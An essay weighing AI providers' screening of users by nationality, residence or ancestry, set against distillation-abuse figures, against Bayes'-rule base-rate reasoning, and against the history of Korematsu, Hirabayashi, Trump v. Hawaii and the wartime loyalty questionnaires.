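# Screening AI Users by Nationality or Ancestry: What Korematsu v. United States Does and Does Not Show

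## Group membership, proxies and individual assessment

Misuse screening is the set of checks an AI provider uses to decide whether to allow, flag, restrict or ban a request or an account. Many of these checks concern what a user does with the model, while others concern who the user is, where they live, or who owns their employer. A provider that refuses service to everyone in a particular country, for example, is applying a group rule, which treats everyone in a category alike, whatever each person has done.

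Korematsu v. United States is the best-known American precedent for restricting a whole group in the name of security. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, accepting the army's judgment that nobody could separate the disloyal from the loyal in time. American courts and politicians have since repudiated the decision. Its relevance to AI providers depends largely on what a provider can find out about each user, and how quickly.

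Distillation means training one AI model on large numbers of another model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but it becomes a problem when a rival does it covertly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counted seven laboratories, all based in China, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

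A provider that accepts such figures could block everyone linked to China, or it could leave the accounts open and judge each request. The block would shut out an engineer in Shenzhen who wants help with a broken website. It would also miss many of the accounts it was meant to stop. In one ten-day period, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Judging each request separately is also unreliable, because a distillation prompt can look ordinary. Anthropic's example asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which an honest customer might well do. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

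### What providers look at, and what they can do

Screening starts with the request. A request classifier is a smaller AI system that scores a prompt or answer for signs of harmful use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several during a conversation, each checking for a particular harm. The next level is the account. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries to catch activity, such as automated influence operations, that looks harmful only in aggregate. Microsoft similarly looks at how often and how severely an Azure customer's prompts and answers trigger the content filters.

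Providers can also use evidence other than the text users write. In the distillation cases, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and timing across accounts, and it traced some accounts to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff there. A provider can also ask users for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, plus a legal name, address and registration number for a business. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company may ask for a copy of a user's ID to confirm eligibility, and that it makes no exceptions.

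Responses to a flag range from human review of the exchange to a ban on the user. Microsoft has employees confirm or correct what its software flagged. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer altogether. A provider can also warn the user, demand identification, or withhold a particular capability. OpenAI, for example, opens some cybersecurity functions only to approved applicants, whom it assesses on identity, risk and intended use, among other things.

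Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with 690,000 for the same months of 2025 in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The two totals may not count quite the same thing, since the later page includes breaches of the company's supported-region policy among the grounds for bans and the earlier one mentions only the usage policy. More important here, the 2026 total does not separate bans for users' conduct from bans for their location. Anthropic's help page on appeals lists both "repeated violations of our Usage Policy" and "account creation from an unsupported location" as reasons for a ban.

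### Six traits that are easy to confuse

"Linked to China" could mean at least six things, and the people a rule covers depend on which meaning it uses.

| Trait | What it is | Does the person choose it? | Can the person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Who one's forebears were | No | No |
| National origin | The country of one's birth, or the one the family came from | No | No |
| Citizenship | Legal membership of a state | Seldom; most people get it at birth | Slowly, and only if a state agrees |
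| Residence | Where one lives | Partly | Yes, by moving |
| Company ownership | Who controls the firm that holds the account | The owners do; staff and customers do not | Owners can sell; an employee can only leave |
| Language | What one speaks or types | Not the first language | One can learn another, and switch between prompts |

Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied for work as a seamstress at a company that hired only US citizens. In Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co. (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court read "national origin" in the federal job discrimination statute as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came, and held that the phrase does not cover citizenship. According to a case summary on LSD.Law, a site for law students, more than 96 percent of workers at the division she applied to had Mexican ancestry, so the citizenship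 rule was not keeping out people of Mexican descent. The EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces the statute, also reads national origin to include the origin of a person's ancestors, and says the law protects people from unfavourable treatment over whom they associate with.

The International Court of Justice drew a similar line after the United Arab Emirates expelled Qataris in 2017 and barred them from entry. Qatar sued under the UN convention against racial discrimination. In *Application of the CERD (Judgment)* (2021), the court decided that "national origin" in the treaty does not include current nationality, and that it therefore could not hear the case. Judge Bhandari disagreed, concluding in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bhandari* that the term does include current nationality. Qatar also argued, more relevantly for software, that the measures affected people because of a Qatari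 accent or dress, including some who were not Qatari citizens.

Under either court's reading, then, a rule about citizenship is not automatically a rule about national origin. But that distinction has little to do with choice, since most people didn't choose their citizenship any more than their ancestry. Anyone who thinks group rules are unfair because people don't choose their group should be nearly as uneasy about rules based on citizenship as about those based on ancestry.

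A provider rarely observes ancestry, or even citizenship, unless it asks for documents. It relies on identity proxies, which are observable traits, such as time zone, language or passport, that stand in for something it cannot observe directly. An internet address suggests where a connection comes from, which suggests residence, which suggests citizenship, which suggests ancestry, and the inference gets weaker at every step. Language is also weak evidence. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that "likely originated in China" and wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, but people in Singapore and Malaysia use that script too, as do emigrants in many other countries. These accounts stood out because they posed as Americans to produce posts for a covert campaign against US data centers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in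 the US* (2026) likewise presents the bans as a response to what the users had done with the models.

Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The restriction on subsidiaries depends on who owns the company, not on employees' personal traits such as nationality or ancestry. A Canadian who works for such a subsidiary in Toronto therefore can't use Claude at work, while a Chinese citizen at an American firm in Seattle can.

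Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait the law protects, such as race or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) points out that disparate treatment in US law requires an intention to discriminate, which most real cases of algorithmic bias lack. A filter on Simplified Chinese could be either, depending on why somebody built it.

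### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A provider considering blocking country X needs to know what share of users from X are abusers. That can be very different from the share of abuse that comes from X.

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait in question, before considering any evidence about individuals. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people or requests that a check wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people or requests that actually involve misuse. A check with a one percent false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the innocent outnumber the guilty by enough.

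Bayes' rule connects these quantities. In odds form:

odds of misuse after the evidence = odds of misuse before it × (share of misusers who show the evidence ÷ share of innocent users who show it)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. To derive the formula, we divide the probability of misuse given the evidence by the probability of innocence given the evidence. The first is the probability of misuse times the probability that a misuser shows the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The second has the same form, so the overall probability of the evidence cancels.

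In a hypothetical example, one account in 1,000 is involved in misuse, and 80 percent of those accounts have a link to country X, compared with 8 percent of the other accounts.

- Odds before: 1 to 999
- Likelihood ratio: 0.80 ÷ 0.08 = 10
- Odds after: 10 to 999, or about 1 to 100, which is a precision of about 1 percent

Four fifths of the abuse comes from X, and a link to X multiplies the odds of misuse by ten. Yet a provider that blocked every account with that link would shut out about a hundred innocent accounts for each guilty one and still miss a fifth of the abusers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the abuse does and how the provider responds. A hundred needless bans are much worse than the nuisance of a hundred needless ID checks, and some of the people banned will have built their work on the service.

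It is easy to count the wrong unit when using real figures. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts and, by its attribution, three companies. The Chinese share of distillation may be enormous when measured in exchanges, but the formula uses the share of users in China who distil anything, and none of these counts measures that.

A provider can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several signals is valid only if the signals are independent both among misusers and among innocent users. A Chinese internet address, a Chinese time zone and prompts in Chinese tend to occur together, so once a provider knows one, the other two add little evidence. If it multiplies the three ratios as if the signals were independent, an account can reach an alarming score before anyone has looked at what it was doing.

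### Three meanings of "individual assessment"

People who object to group rules usually want individual assessment, meaning a decision based on evidence about the particular person or request. In practice, the term covers three different demands, and a provider can meet one while ignoring the other two.

The least demanding form of individual assessment requires only evidence about the particular user, and any fact about them counts, including the nationality on their passport. A provider that inspects each user's documents and then refuses everyone of one nationality has assessed them individually in this sense, but it has also applied a group rule.

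Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of individual attention is worth, and Binns (2017) sets out the dispute in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Statistical discrimination, as economists use the term, means using generalisations about a group to infer things about its members, as when border guards search travellers from Muslim-majority countries more harshly. A popular objection is that this fails to treat people as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that generalising is unavoidable. An employer who stops rejecting smokers and instead gives applicants a productivity test is still reasoning from how people with such scores tend to perform, and some who fail the test would have been good workers. On this view, the real complaint is about imprecision, meaning how many people the rule misjudges and how hard it would be to do better. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives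 on Fairness* (2019) fits with this view, noting that statistical discrimination may shrink or vanish once better information about the individual is available. Until then, the imprecision harms some people. In an example from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a firm that generalises about women's likelihood of leaving penalises the women who were unlikely to leave.

Schauer is right that every test generalises, including request classifiers. But that point does not address the stricter demand for evidence of the person's own conduct. Someone who asks a model for working malware could have chosen not to, but nobody can avoid a flag based on ancestry by behaving well. Two signals might have the same likelihood ratio and still differ in this respect, so precision alone cannot settle whether a rule is fair.

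Assessing users by their own conduct is difficult when a provider can't tell them apart. One proxy network, a service that resells access to people whom the provider does not serve, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers presumably just wanted a chatbot. Ordinary business accounts can present a milder version of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious activity passes a threshold, the company may suspend a whole organisation's access to the affected models if the organisation has not given each end user a separate identifier. With identifiers, it can suspend only the user involved. Anthropic encourages developers to assign user IDs for much the same reason. Without them, people can lose a service because of something another user actually did.

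The remaining demand is that users get a chance to answer, before or after the decision. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules provide for human review and warnings before it suspends an individual user, and let the user appeal to support staff before a seven-day suspension ends. Anthropic can require identification from accounts that seem to operate from unsupported countries, and bans those that fail to provide it, so these users can answer before they are banned. For other bans, the appeal comes afterwards. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the number appealed. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because that rate is a share of all innocent users, not of bans, and because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Fraudsters with thousands of disposable accounts, for example, have little reason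 to appeal.

The value of a hearing also depends on what the user is allowed to dispute. A user banned by Anthropic for repeated violations can argue that the requests were harmless, but a user banned for signing up from an unsupported location can argue only that Anthropic got the location wrong, because the ban was not based on harm.

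## Korematsu: excluding a whole group because its members could not be sorted in time

Fred Korematsu had a trial, but he could dispute almost nothing. A military order made it a crime for anyone of Japanese ancestry to be in San Leandro, California, after noon on 9 May 1942. He was of Japanese ancestry, he was in San Leandro on 30 May, and he agreed that he had known about the order. His loyalty had no bearing on the charge, and nobody questioned it. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cleared him in *Korematsu v. United States* (1984), the judge noted that he had never left the United States and had registered for the draft.

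President Franklin Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It let the Secretary of War and his commanders mark out military areas and keep "any or all persons" out of them. The order named no race or nationality, and Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army in the western states, chose which group to exclude. In March, Congress made it a crime to disobey his orders, and DeWitt imposed a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. on German and Italian aliens and on everyone of Japanese ancestry. The curfew therefore applied to US citizens with Japanese parents but not to those with German parents. DeWitt issued the exclusion orders district by district, starting with about fifty families on Bainbridge Island in Washington State. Exclusion Order No. 34, of 3 May, covered San Leandro.

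As Justice Owen Roberts recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), an order of 27 March forbade people of Japanese ancestry to leave the area where Korematsu lived, and an order of 3 May forbade them to stay. The only lawful place for him was an "assembly center", a guarded camp from which the army sent most people on to longer-term camps inland. He stayed where he was. A federal court convicted him in September and put him on probation for five years, but the army still took him to an assembly center.

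DeWitt counted over 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry on the Pacific coast. Justice Frank Murphy counted 70,000 American citizens among them, or about 62 percent. An archived encyclopedia article, *Internment of Japanese Americans*, gives the same share and a total of about 120,000 people in the camps.

### Justice Black's argument

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in December 1944, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

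1. Laws that restrict a single racial group are "immediately suspect", and courts must give them "the most rigid scrutiny". Public necessity can sometimes justify such laws. Racial antagonism never can.
2. The Court had already upheld the curfew, in Hirabayashi v. United States (1943), as a precaution against espionage and sabotage.
3. Exclusion is much harsher than a curfew, but it serves the same purpose, and the army had concluded that the curfew was not enough.
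4. The group included an "unascertained number" of disloyal people, although most of its members were loyal.
5. The army had found that it could not immediately separate the disloyal from the loyal, and the Court could not reject that finding.
6. The army could therefore exclude the whole group for a time. Since its reason was the difficulty of sorting people, it was not punishing them out of hostility to their race.

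Nearly everything depends on step 5, which Black worded carefully. He wrote that the Court could not reject the army's view that sorting was impossible, but he did not find that the view was correct. By this point the Court has largely abandoned the rigid scrutiny of step 1. Muller (2010) makes the same complaint in *Hirabayashi and the Invasion Evasion*, arguing that the Court announced an extremely demanding test and then applied it loosely.

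The Court in Korematsu let the army exclude a group without showing that its members were more likely than other people to be spies, although people sometimes say the case was about statistical risk. A statistical argument would need a rate of disloyalty within the group and some idea of the rate outside it. Black gave neither, and by his own account nobody knew the number. Justice William Douglas had been blunter the year before, in a separate opinion in Hirabayashi that the Ninth Circuit's *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987) reprints. He wrote that when the danger is great and time is short, temporary treatment on a group basis may be the only practical course "whatever the ultimate percentage of those who are detained for cause".

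Steps 4 to 6 apply however small the disloyal share of a group is. Every large population includes a few people who would help an enemy and whom the police can't identify in time, so the same steps would equally have justified excluding the coast's German Americans or its Presbyterians. The belief that Japanese ancestry made people more dangerous confined the argument to one group. Black took that belief from Hirabayashi without defending it. In that case, Chief Justice Harlan Stone had pointed to "ethnic affiliations with an invading enemy".

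Black did cite one figure, that about five thousand citizens had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. But they refused on a loyalty questionnaire that the government gave to people it had already locked up, so whatever the refusals meant, they could not have informed the 1942 decision.

He also insisted that the case concerned only exclusion, and that the lawfulness of the camps was a separate matter. The same day, in Ex parte Endo, the Court held that the government had no authority to keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal.

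### The dissents

Roberts thought this separation was a fiction. Korematsu's only legal option was to report to a camp, so in Roberts's view the government had convicted him for refusing to be imprisoned because of his ancestry. Black replied that the order of 3 May had replaced the earlier one, so the two did not conflict. That answers the technical objection, but obeying the later order still meant going to a camp.

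Roberts had little objection to emergency exclusions in themselves. He compared them to the line that firefighters draw around a fire, and wrote that he might agree with the majority if the case had been about that kind of exclusion. A fire line applies to everyone alike, based on where they are standing and regardless of who their parents were.

Murphy attacked the belief that the majority had left unchallenged. DeWitt had defended the exclusion in an official report, and Murphy found that its evidence consisted largely of identity proxies: Japanese-language schools, emperor-worship ceremonies, dual citizenship, schooling in Japan, and homes near "strategic points". Murphy answered that other immigrants had run language schools for generations, that dual citizenship came from a Japanese law claiming the children of Japanese nationals wherever they were born, and that families had settled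 where they could find work, years before the war made those locations look suspicious. DeWitt never asked whether disloyal people showed any of these traits more often than loyal people did.

DeWitt also treated good behaviour as a bad sign. He wrote that the absence of any sabotage up to mid-February 1942 was a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. This can't be right, because if an act of sabotage would have raised the odds of a plot, the lack of one has to lower them, at least a little. Murphy read the clean record as some evidence that most of these people were loyal and that ordinary policing was working.

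Murphy also argued that the government had time to hold individual hearings. He granted that the fear of invasion in the spring of 1942 was real and that commanders need wide discretion. But nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, nearly eight before the last order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last person. The government had held investigations and hearings for people of German and Italian ancestry. Murphy could not see why it was impossible to do the same for the 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry, or at least for the 70,000 who were citizens, especially when so many were children or elderly.

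He noted in a footnote that soon after war broke out in 1939, 112 British tribunals examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months. They freed about 64,000 from internment and any special restrictions, and interned 2,000. The remaining 8,000 or so presumably stayed at liberty under some restrictions. At that pace, about 110 cases per tribunal per month, the same number of tribunals could have heard the cases of the 70,000 American citizens who were excluded in under six months, and those of all 112,000 excluded people in about nine.

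The British example is weaker than Murphy suggested. His figures came from a 1940 law journal article and a congressional report, and histories of the tribunals usually put the number interned lower, at under 600. Many of the people who appeared were refugees from the Nazis, whose sympathies were easier to guess. A bigger problem is that when Germany overran France and the Low Countries in the spring of 1940, the British government interned thousands of men whom the tribunals had cleared. It then spent the next year or so releasing most of them. A country at war can evidently sort tens of thousands of people in a few months, but a frightened government may not abide by the results.

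Justice Robert Jackson's argument differed from Murphy's. He asked the reader to imagine four people in San Leandro: a German enemy alien, an Italian enemy alien, a citizen of American-born ancestors convicted of treason but out on parole, and Korematsu. Only Korematsu would be breaking the order, because he belonged to "a race from which there is no way to resign". Jackson did not claim to know whether the exclusion made military sense. No court had taken evidence on the question, and the majority was relying on DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement". He thought judges would always be in this position with military orders, because the army can't reveal its intelligence in open court.

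Jackson therefore would not have stopped the army, only refused to help it by convicting people. He argued that a bad military order ends with the emergency, whereas a judgment that approves it becomes a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for anyone with a plausible claim of urgent need. This position is odd, since it would have reversed Korematsu's conviction but left him in the camp. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the facts. Murphy assumed in his dissent that judges can check a claim of necessity. In 1944 they could not have, because the War Department had rewritten the document they would have needed to examine.

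### "No time" and "cannot be done"

In its 1943 Hirabayashi brief, the government told the Supreme Court that the army had needed to deal with the entire group "at once" and could not wait for a programme of "sifting". Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Court, added in a memorandum that the government did not consider loyalty hearings inappropriate in general, only unavailable in the circumstances.

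DeWitt, who had given the orders, disagreed. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1986), Judge Donald Voorhees of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington compared the two versions of DeWitt's report. In the version he sent to Washington in April 1943, DeWitt wrote that it was "not that there was insufficient time" to tell the loyal from the disloyal, but that an exact separation of the "sheep from the goats" was "unfeasible". He added that the exclusion would have to continue for the rest of the war.

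This alarmed John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War. According to *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, an entry in the Densho Encyclopedia, a reference work on the wartime incarceration, McCloy saw that the passage undermined the War Department's claims about the lack of time for hearings. The department drew up 55 changes. DeWitt at first refused to alter a word, then gave in. In the published version, "no ready means existed" for telling people apart, and the covering letter had a new sentence stating that "time was of the essence". The department gathered up the original copies and burned them, along with the proofs and notes, but it missed one copy, which Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a federal commission, noticed on an archivist's desk in 1982.

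Murphy quoted "time was of the essence" in his dissent to attack it. He had no way of knowing that the War Department had written the phrase and that DeWitt had originally written nearly the opposite.

Some people in the War Department, including McCloy, do seem to have believed the explanation that the government gave in court. In a telephone call in January 1943, months before the report existed, DeWitt told McCloy that there would have been no evacuation if anyone could determine these people's loyalty. McCloy answered that the front had seemed immediate and "we couldn't sort them out immediately". But DeWitt issued the order, and Fahy conceded to the justices that the commanding general's reasons were what mattered.

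The claim that there was no time to sort the loyal from the disloyal is easily confused with the claim that they could not be sorted at all, because both lead to removing the whole group. A shortage of time is temporary, and anyone can check whether it has passed. If sorting is impossible, the restriction never has to end, as DeWitt himself concluded. Judges also have some reason to defer to the military on whether an invasion is coming. But Judge Voorhees pointed out that whether a particular person is loyal is a question of fact, of the sort that courts settle every day. He thought that if the justices had known DeWitt's real reason, they would not have had to defer to a general about it.

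An AI provider could make either claim. A provider that blocks a country during a wave of distillation, until it has built a way to detect the accounts responsible, is claiming that it has no time to sort users. Six months later, its customers can reasonably ask whether it has built the detector. A provider that says honest and dishonest prompts look the same is claiming that sorting cannot be done, and it should be able to show that it tried.

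Even the claim that time was short had weak support. It depended on the threat of a Japanese invasion, which the Hirabayashi brief called the "principal danger". Muller found in the military archives that in early 1942 senior army and navy officers considered an invasion of the West Coast impracticable and were not preparing for one. The army was more concerned with scaling back the coast's defences against a land attack. In early February, before Roosevelt signed his order, officers gave members of Congress the same assessment. The Justice Department's lawyers wrote the brief even though they knew of these assessments by the autumn of 1942 at the latest. Muller can only guess why, but suggests that the old image of an Asian horde flooding across the Pacific may have influenced even lawyers who resisted other slurs.

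### How many loyal people for each suspect

The government's best estimate of the number of dangerous people came from the navy. Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle had studied Japanese for three years in Tokyo and was in charge of naval intelligence in Los Angeles. He sent *Japanese Question, Report on* to the Chief of Naval Operations in January 1942, about three weeks before the executive order. He wrote that at least three quarters of the American-born citizens were loyal, and that most of the immigrants were at least passively so. Most of the immigrants were aliens only because US law did not let them naturalise. Ringle estimated that less than three percent of the total, "or about 3500", would act as saboteurs or agents. The most dangerous were already in custody, or belonged to organisations whose members the navy and the FBI largely knew. He thought the "Japanese problem" was no more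 serious than the German, Italian or Communist one, and recommended that boards of army, navy and Justice Department officials review individual cases.

Ringle gave the mainland population as about 127,000, so 3,500 possible agents would be 2.8 percent of it, or one for about every 35 other people. If all 3,500 lived among the 112,000 people whom DeWitt counted on the coast, there would be 31 others for each possible agent. The copy on the Navy Department Library's *Ringle Report on Japanese Internment* page reads "about 300" instead of 3,500, which would raise the ratio above 400 to one. But 300 is far less than three percent of 127,000, so somebody probably dropped a digit.

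The exclusion order flagged everyone in the group, so its precision equaled the group's base rate, which was under three percent. The order's real yield was even lower, because people whom the FBI had already arrested or could have arrested from its lists should not count toward it.

A ratio of 35 to one can be acceptable when the burden on each person is small. Airport guards search far more than 35 travellers for every weapon they find. The ratio is appalling here because the army took those 35 people's homes and sent most of them to camps. It also depends on Ringle's estimate, which he based on his contacts and experience, not a survey. And it counts likely agents, whereas the Supreme Court wrote of "disloyal" people. By Ringle's figures, up to a quarter of the American-born might not have been reliably loyal, but most of those would never have committed sabotage. A security measure should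 be aimed at the smaller group of likely agents, which the Court's term "disloyal" did not separate from the larger one.

The army could also have easily improved the ratio without sorting everyone. DeWitt asked for an "exact separation", which no court or intelligence service could have supplied. But Voorhees observed that the government could have cleared tens of thousands of infants, schoolchildren, housewives, and infirm and elderly people with very little effort. Suppose it had let 40,000 of them stay and had missed no agents by doing so. At Ringle's rate, the 72,000 people still excluded would have included about 3,100 possible agents, or one for about every 22 others. Excluding them would still have been terrible, though a good deal less so, and clearing the 40,000 would have taken a few weeks with the census.

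Ringle also judged some people by group. He considered the Kibei, American-born citizens who had spent their formative years in Japan, the most dangerous element of all. He wanted officials to treat them as enemy aliens and detain many of them, and he wanted members of certain societies detained immediately. These groups were much narrower than everyone of Japanese ancestry, and membership in a society such as the Japanese navy league at least depended on something the person had done.

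Ringle also saw that the number of dangerous people could grow. Japanese Americans were losing jobs, licences and customers, and he warned that if this went on there would "most certainly be outbreaks of sabotage, riots, and other civil strife". He thought interning everyone would alienate thousands of people who would otherwise be loyal. Similarly, an AI provider that bans honest users in some country gives them a reason to sign up through the proxy services that distillers use, which could make the two groups harder to tell apart.

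None of this reached the justices. The navy decided not to challenge the army, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, and the recommendations had little effect. Edward Ennis, who was in charge of the government's Hirabayashi brief, found Ringle's work in April 1943 and warned Fahy that keeping quiet about it "might approximate the suppression of evidence". The brief did not mention Ringle's work, as the Ninth Circuit later noted.

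The same thing happened in Korematsu, over a footnote. DeWitt's published report claimed that people on the coast had been signalling to Japanese ships by lamp and radio. *Fancy Dancing in the Marble Palace* (Irons, 1986) describes how Ennis and a colleague, John Burling, had the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission check this claim, and both agencies refuted it. (Irons, a political scientist, found many of the documents and later represented Korematsu and Hirabayashi.) The two lawyers drafted a footnote telling the Court that the report conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". Fahy softened this to a conflict with the department's "views". After McCloy complained, the final version mentioned no conflict. In court, Fahy then assured the justices that "no person in any responsible position has ever taken a contrary position" on the need for the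 evacuation. Irons calls this a flat-out lie, which seems fair, since the Attorney General had raised objections with Roosevelt at the time.

### Clearing the convictions

In 1980, Congress set up a commission on the wartime removals. It heard more than 720 witnesses, and in reports from 1982 and 1983 it concluded unanimously that military necessity had not justified the exclusion. It blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and "a failure of political leadership". In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving internee.

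Korematsu asked for a writ of coram nobis, a rarely used order that corrects a factual error behind a conviction after the sentence is over. The government declined to defend the conviction, but it wanted the court to drop the case without examining its lawyers' conduct. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused, and in 1984 she vacated the conviction after finding that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts. The writ corrects only errors of fact, so she could not overturn the Supreme Court's legal reasoning. She wrote that it stood "for whatever precedential value it may still have".

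Judges and scholars have disagreed about whether the truth would have changed the result in 1944. Patel thought nobody could know. Voorhees, ruling on Gordon Hirabayashi's similar petition two years after Patel, thought it probably would have, at least on exclusion. The legal scholar Jerry Kang, whose argument Muller summarises, doubts it and attributes the outcome to the Court's own racism. There is something to Kang's view, since a majority content with an "unascertained number" was not demanding much from the army. But the justices initially favoured the government by a single vote, and Douglas had voted to reverse and drafted a dissent before he changed sides, so it would not have taken much to keep him in dissent.

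### Trump v. Hawaii

The Supreme Court returned to Korematsu in Trump v. Hawaii (2018). In September 2017 President Donald Trump had restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, most with Muslim majorities. His administration said that most of these governments did not share enough information for American officials to vet their citizens reliably. The challengers argued that the real reason was hostility to Islam, and pointed to Trump's campaign promise to bar Muslims from entering the country. The Court upheld the restrictions 5–4. It asked only whether they had a plausible justification apart from religious hostility, and found that they did.

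Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, compared the decision to Korematsu. In both cases, she argued, the government cited a vague national security threat to justify a sweeping exclusion, there was strong evidence of hostility to the group, and the government would not show the courts what its own agencies had found. Chief Justice John Roberts answered for the majority that Korematsu had "nothing to do with this case". Forcing citizens into camps because of their race was unlawful, he wrote, and it was wrong to compare that to a neutral policy on the admission of foreigners. Because the dissent had raised Korematsu, he also declared that it "was gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, borrowing Jackson's words, that it had no place in law under the Constitution.

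Whether the majority repeated the reasoning it disowned depends on what that reasoning was. Roberts identified it with the race-based removal of citizens, and on that reading he is right that the cases are very different. The 2017 restrictions concerned nationality, not ancestry, and applied to foreigners seeking to enter, who have much weaker claims than people already living in their own homes. His point about neutral wording is less convincing, because Executive Order 9066 named no group either. But if the reasoning was step 5 of Black's argument, the majority repeated a good part of it. The government again told the Court that it could not reliably tell the dangerous from the harmless within a group, and the Court again declined to examine closely whether that was so.

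Justice Stephen Breyer wanted to examine whether officials were granting the case-by-case waivers the policy promised. He thought the policy would be much easier to defend if people who qualified were getting them. There was little evidence that they were. In the first month, the State Department had approved two waivers out of 6,555 eligible applicants.

### The curfew case is still standing

No justice in Trump v. Hawaii repudiated Hirabayashi, the unanimous decision Black had relied on in Korematsu. Voorhees vacated Hirabayashi's conviction for defying the exclusion order but left the curfew conviction in place, reasoning that a curfew was a relatively mild burden and that the justices would have upheld it whatever DeWitt's reasons were. On appeal in 1987, the Ninth Circuit vacated that conviction too, because the government had defended both orders with a single theory of military necessity.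 As with Korematsu, clearing the defendant did not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. Muller notes that justices have continued to cite Hirabayashi without apparent embarrassment, including Clarence Thomas in 2004, who used it to support deferring to the executive about the facts behind wartime detentions. In an abstract on the Legal History Blog's *Muller on Hirabayashi as the "Second Monster"* (2019) page, he complains that after 2018 some people celebrated Korematsu's demise and others doubted the Court's sincerity, but nobody paid attention to the curfew case.

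Muller (2018), in *The Supreme Court was right to overturn Korematsu*, considers the 1943 curfew decision, *Hirabayashi v. United States*, more dangerous than *Korematsu*. No American government is likely to remove everyone of one ancestry from a coast again, but a curfew is "less repressive and arguably more repeatable". The measures an AI provider can take against a whole group of users, such as demanding extra identification or withholding a capability for a few months, are milder than a curfew, and a company can describe nearly all of them as modest and temporary. Jackson joined the Court in approving the curfew as a modest and temporary measure, in an opinion that Stone hedged as carefully as he could. Eighteen months later, over Jackson's dissent, the majority cited that opinion as the reason for approving a much harsher measure.

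## The loyalty questionnaires: individual scores built from group traits

John McCloy defended the exclusion by saying that the army had lacked the time to tell the loyal from the disloyal. By October 1942 the government had over 100,000 people in guarded camps and plenty of time to judge their loyalty, but still no way of doing it. McCloy wanted to let the Nisei, the American-born children of the Japanese immigrants, fight in the war. The army could not reasonably arm men it was holding as possible saboteurs, so the government began to look for a way to judge them.

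DeWitt's headquarters saw that loyalty reviews would undermine its case for the exclusion. *Ending the Exclusion*, a chapter in the report of the commission that Congress set up in 1980, quotes telephone calls in which DeWitt's aide Karl Bendetsen and his colleague Braun looked for a way to defend their position. Braun pointed out that if the army could judge loyalty now, it should have done so while people were still in the assembly centers, before spending $80 million on camps inland. His best answer was "well maybe we could, though we didn't think so at the time". Bendetsen wondered whether their ideas about "the Oriental" had been "all cock-eyed". The War Department went ahead with the reviews over DeWitt's objections.

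### Questions 27 and 28

In February 1943, ten teams of soldiers and camp staff took a 28-question form to the camps. The full commission report, *Personal Justice Denied*, quotes the two questions that caused trouble. Question 27 asked men of draft age whether they would serve in combat wherever the army sent them. Everyone else, including elderly immigrants, had to say whether they would join the women's army corps or the army nurses. Question 28 asked people to "swear unqualified allegiance to the United States" and to "forswear any form of allegiance or obedience to the Japanese emperor".

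The War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, extended the form to everyone over 17, hoping to speed up releases. It called its version an "Application for Leave Clearance". Many people took the title to mean that answering yes would force them out of the camp, with no home or savings to go back to. One witness told the commission that for the head of such a family "the issue is survival, not loyalty".

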